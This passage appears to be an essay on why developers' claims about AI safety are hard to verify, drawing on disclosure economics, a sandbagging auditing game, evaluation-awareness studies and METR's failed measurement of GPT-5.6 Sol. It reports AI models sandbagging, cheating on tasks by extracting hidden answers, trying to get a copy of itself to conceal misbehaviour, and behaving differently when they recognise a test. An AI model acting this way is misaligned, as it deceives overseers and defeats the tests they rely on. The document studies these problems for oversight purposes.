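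A promise of honesty helps only with deliberate concealment. A developer that has overlooked an ability can sincerely declare that it knows of none and still mislead everyone who relies on the declaration. The promise may even discourage the developer from testing, since it never has to report results it doesn't have. A contract can correct this by requiring specific tests on set dates. But if the model is misleading its testers, the developer can run every required test and report every score accurately without learning what the model can do.

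### When silence counts as bad news

The silent exit from METR's pilot undermined reasoning that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out in 1981. As the companies with the best results publish them, silence looks increasingly bad, until nearly every company is better off publishing.

The argument works only if companies can prove their claims. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes by Xu Jiang of Duke University, lists two more assumptions, that disclosure costs nothing and that the audience knows the company has the information. These conditions often don't hold for AI developers. Outsiders may not know whether a developer has tested for an ability at all, and proving a result can expose trade secrets.

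Jiang notes that companies withhold some information when disclosure is costly. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and proving a score lowers a developer's payoff by 10 points. A developer with score *t* gets *t* − 10 if it proves its score. If every developer below *t* keeps quiet, outsiders credit each of them with the average, *t*/2. The two amounts are equal when *t* is 20, so the bottom fifth stay silent. If the loss is 30 points, the bottom three-fifths do. An enclave that certified scores without exposing the model could reduce this loss and bring more bad results into the open.

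A developer may also be unsure whether its audience will see a result as good or bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses companies that don't know what their audience prefers. A high score on a hacking test might alarm a regulator but attract customers who want a capable model. Outsiders then can't tell whether a developer that withholds its score is hiding strength or weakness.

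A developer that can't prove a claim about its AI can only assert it. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because they are equally easy to make whether they are true or false. If one model in ten is dangerous and every developer says its own model is safe, a listener should still put the chance that any given model is dangerous at 10%. A fine for lying would make the statements more informative, but only if the truth might come out later and someone could prove that the developer had known it.

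### Signals that cost something

A developer's actions are more believable than its statements when a developer with something to hide would lose too much by taking the same actions. Suppose a developer values its partners' confidence at 30, and opening its internal records to an evaluator takes staff time worth 5. If the developer is hiding a serious problem, there is also a 60% chance that the evaluator will find and publish it, and the developer would then lose 100. An honest developer gives up 5 to gain 30. A dishonest one would expect to lose 65, which is more than it could gain, so it refuses, and its partners can infer from the refusal that it is hiding something.

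This works only if the evaluator can publish what it finds. If redactions cut the chance of publication to 20%, the dishonest developer expects to lose 25 by opening its records but gain confidence worth 30, so it will open them too. Partners then learn nothing from the access itself, because both kinds of developer would grant it.

Some disclosures have been embarrassing enough to count as evidence of candour. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, it told an outside evaluator about incidents during internal use. According to METR (2026), the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI would probably not have volunteered this if its main aim had been to make the model look safe, although it could still have held back something worse.

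Delaying a release also costs a developer money, but it reveals little about whether the model is dangerous, because a month's lost sales cost about the same either way. If the product was otherwise ready to sell, the delay does show how much the developer will give up for safety. Outsiders may struggle to tell a cautious delay from an ordinary engineering one.

None of these signals can distinguish a developer whose model is safe from one that doesn't know about a problem in its model. Both expect to spend only the 5 in staff time, so both will open their records equally readily.

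### Can evaluators catch a model that underperforms?

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI, split into two teams. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to score below their real ability on at least one test. The other team had to find those two without knowing how many there were.

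The searchers first had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activity inside the models. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They classified a model correctly if they were at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that any other model was. The table shows how confident they were that each model was sandbagging.

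| Model | What it really did | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Tried its best | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Tried its best | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Tried its best | 95% | 95% |

The searchers got one model right in the first stage and two in the second. A coin toss for each model would have gotten two or three right on average. In the first stage they even wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. They were misled partly because the other models had harmless oddities that looked suspicious in transcripts.

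More time would probably have helped. The searchers ran out of time before they could train Oak on the hacking test, and later analysis suggested that doing so would have exposed it. The first stage took 160 hours, roughly a working week for four people, while SecureBio had only four business days with Astra.

The most encouraging result was that evaluators can sometimes remove sandbagging without detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test brought both underperforming models up to full performance. It also improved some harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator that only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score without knowing why it rose. But the evaluator needs permission to train the model and a correct answer to train it on, and that answer may not exist for a task no human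 has managed.

These results don't establish general detection rates. Taylor and colleagues had one team of searchers and only ten models, five of them from an easier practice round. Their underperforming models also resemble what a dishonest developer would build more than a model that learned to sandbag by accident. A model might be easier to catch if it reasons openly about underperforming, or harder if it adapts to the evaluator's methods.

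Asking a model whether it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, doesn't work well. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to two ordinary Llama models from Meta. The larger falsely confessed on three and the smaller on six. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found a telltale pattern in the answers of one small model told to underperform, but warns that a more sophisticated model might not leave one.

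Another approach does not require knowing the model's true ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without a note warning that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its abilities. If the model does worse after reading the warning, it has shown a willingness to sandbag. But a model that recognised the comparison as a test might do equally well in both cases.

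### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces how it grew during an experimental training run that was part of developing OpenAI's o3. The run came before any safety training and aimed only to improve the model's abilities. At the start, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of such tests. By the end, it did so in 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on alignment tests.

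The same measure stayed at zero throughout on tests of ability, which suggests that the immediate problem was greater for tests of behavior. But on both kinds of test, the model reasoned more often about how someone might grade or monitor it, and this reasoning could eventually affect its ability scores too.

Counting a model's written remarks also underestimates its awareness, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), asks how far testers can trust the results if a model has shown awareness in 20% of them and not in the other 80%.

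Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them 746 records of both and asking which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, where guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best. Some earlier estimates of this ability may have been too low, because questions that bring it out in one model can work poorly on another.

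A model that can tell it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result. Hobbhahn describes experiments in which Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when they removed remarks about being in a test and fell when they inserted them. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1%, and another in which voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour. Test awareness probably matters a lot for some models and tests and hardly at all for others, so an evaluator has to check each time.

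Good behaviour after safety training is especially hard to interpret. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, a model had an incentive to falsify a log. Late in the experimental run, it misbehaved in 95.2% of cases and reasoned about grading or monitoring in 54.9%. In the finished o3, these figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing such thoughts down.

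Some evaluators have already declined to draw conclusions. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), apparently referring to this decision, explains that the evaluator thought the model voiced awareness of being tested too often for the tests to be reliable. Three months later, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of such awareness it had yet seen. Declining to draw a conclusion is useful to outsiders, provided they learn that the evaluator examined the model and couldn't reach a verdict.

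### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers can also fail to measure a model that makes little effort to hide anything. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

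When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). When it excluded those attempts, the estimate rose to about 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), because little evidence remained on the longest tasks. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

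The lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest estimate is about 24 times greater. How to score cheating depends partly on the danger in question. An employer that wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone worried about hacking should note that stealing the answer took skill, though not the skill the test was designed to measure.

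METR's own measurement of Sol failed, but METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Its conclusion therefore depended more on OpenAI's honesty and competence than it would have if the measurement had worked.

METR also found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because if OpenAI could catch cheating and attempts at concealment, it could probably catch more serious misalignment too. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, in case it had learned to avoid detection. A partner that sees only a falling number of incidents can't tell whether the model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better.

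### What inside access adds

An outsider's degree of access determines what they can learn about a model. Someone using a public interface can see how the model responds to requests they choose. Someone who can download the weights can also train the model, which was the most useful technique in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. Both developers publish weights, but these don't include a record of how the company trained the model or what went wrong during internal use.

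To evaluate Sol, METR used the final model and a version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, which users don't normally see, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire. In an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that no change in the model's architecture or training incentives had seriously increased the risk. An outsider would have struggled to establish this by questioning the finished model.

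Inside access can also reveal how much remains unknown. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But some of the behaviour it learned about gave it the impression that similar behaviour might have gone undetected. METR was confident in its conclusion partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

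Developers with full access face similar limits. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had an AI model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. thezvi doubts this will remain true of more capable models.

A large sample of transcripts helps only if the model sometimes reveals that it is sandbagging. If it sandbagged in 1% of transcripts and admitted this in a tenth of those, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one admission. The chance would fall to about 10% if it admitted sandbagging in only a hundredth of those transcripts.

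In its June progress report, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for assessing misalignment than tests of one model at its public release. OpenAI's experience with Sol supports this view, because it discovered some of the most worrying behaviour while its own staff were using the model. METR says determining whether future models have merely learned to evade monitoring will require deep access to internal systems.

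### What a passed test is worth

The value of a passing result depends on how often the test catches dangerous models. If 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability and the test never flags a safe one, all 900 safe models pass. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, the other 10 also pass. A model that passes then has a 10/910, or 1.1%, chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test.

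If the test catches only 30% of the 100 dangerous models, then 70 pass, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous falls only from 10% to 70/970, or 7.2%. In both cases the developer can announce that its model passed a test with no false alarms, but the announcement is much stronger evidence of safety when the test catches more of the dangerous models.

If the developer runs the test itself and hides one failure in five, 18 of the 90 dangerous models that the stronger test catches would still appear to pass, along with the 10 it misses. The chance that a model that appears to pass is dangerous would then be 28/928, or 3.0%, well below the 7.2% when an honest developer uses the weaker test. Honesty about results matters much less with the weaker test, where hiding one failure in five raises the chance only from 7.2% to 7.8%.

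Repeating a weak test may help less than it appears to. Three independent tests that each catch 30% of dangerous models would together miss about 34% of them (0.7³), and the chance that a model passing all three is dangerous would fall to 3.7%. If all three tests miss the same models, that chance stays at 7.2%, the same as after one test. Three evaluators who use similar methods, or whom the model recognises equally easily, may provide little more protection than one.

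False alarms are another problem. If the stronger test also flagged half of the safe models, it would flag 90 dangerous models and 450 safe ones. Only one flag in six would be correct, so a developer could reasonably resist an automatic ban based on the test. In the first stage of Taylor and colleagues' study, the searchers were suspicious of every harmless model, which suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem in practice.

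### What survives of trust, contracts and ownership

Calculative trust is weakest here, because self-enforcing cooperation depends on the chance of detecting a breach, and that chance is close to zero. Goodwill trust works better, because a developer with real scruples will share failed tests and staff doubts, and will admit when it can't explain a result. This gives its partner a more accurate picture of the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

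Contracts can still set terms for investigating what a model can do. A court can establish whether OpenAI let an evaluator read Sol's raw reasoning for 20 days or train a copy of the model, even though it can't easily establish what Sol can do. An agreement could also require the developer to report internal incidents and forbid it from penalising a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training. Training records could show whether a developer complied with the ban.

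Before they see any results, the parties should also decide how to treat ambiguous ones. Otherwise, a developer with estimates of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours can choose the one that permits a release. An agreement might require both sides to plan for the highest estimate until a better test rules it out. That would sometimes delay a harmless model, but it would give the developer a reason to help improve the test.

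Owning an AI model gives a party control over it but not an understanding of it. Safran could accept a closed core in CFM International's engines because it could measure how the finished engine performed, but the owner of an AI model may be unable to measure the model's most dangerous abilities. The owner can still use residual control to order more tests or keep the model from the public. But it has to be willing to give up revenue over an unproven danger, and an investor that bears only a small part of the harm may not be.

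### Rules that work without knowing the ability

Some rules apply regardless of what the model can do. A developer might have to limit a new model to a small group of users for its first month, keep it away from outside networks, or cap the computing power its agents can use. An inspector can check compliance with these limits using user records and access logs, and hardware attestation could confirm which model the developer was running.

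In its four-company pilot, METR organised its evidence about AI agents into means, motive and opportunity. Even when people are unsure about a model's abilities and intentions, they can restrict its opportunities. For instance, a cap on computing power limits how many copies of an agent can run at once, and so how much damage they can do before anyone notices.

The earlier test results show when such limits are worthwhile. Suppose a full release would bring benefits of 50 but cause harm of 1,000 if the model were dangerous, while a limited release would bring benefits of 10 and cause harm of at most 50. After the strong test, a full release is better, with an expected value of about 50 − 11 = 39, against about 9 for a limited one. After the weak test, a full release has an expected value of about 50 − 72 = −22, while a limited one is still worth about 6. People can therefore choose a sensible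 level of access without first establishing whether the model is dangerous.

A limited release also produces evidence. If a model's danger had a 50% chance of becoming apparent in the first month, a month without incident would reduce the 7.2% chance of danger to 3.7%, and a full release would become worthwhile. METR reasoned similarly when it took into account Claude Opus 4.6's uneventful weeks in public use. This evidence is weaker for an ability that almost nobody tries to use, or for a danger that appears only when many copies of a model work together.

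Developers can also apply safeguards without determining exactly how capable each model is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and its two cheaper relatives, Terra and Luna, as having "High" capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI still fitted the safeguards to what it believed each model could do, so it did not avoid the measurement problem altogether.

Limits on training compute go further, because they can apply before a model exists. But compute is a crude measure of danger, since a dangerous model may fall below the limit and a harmless one may exceed it. Setting the limit also requires at least a rough guess about what models trained with that much compute can do.

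All such precautions also hold back safe models. If one model in ten is dangerous, a rule that applies to all of them restricts nine harmless models for every dangerous one. As with audits, a developer would find the limits easier to accept if its competitors had to follow them too. Each developer could check that the others were complying without knowing what any of their models could do.
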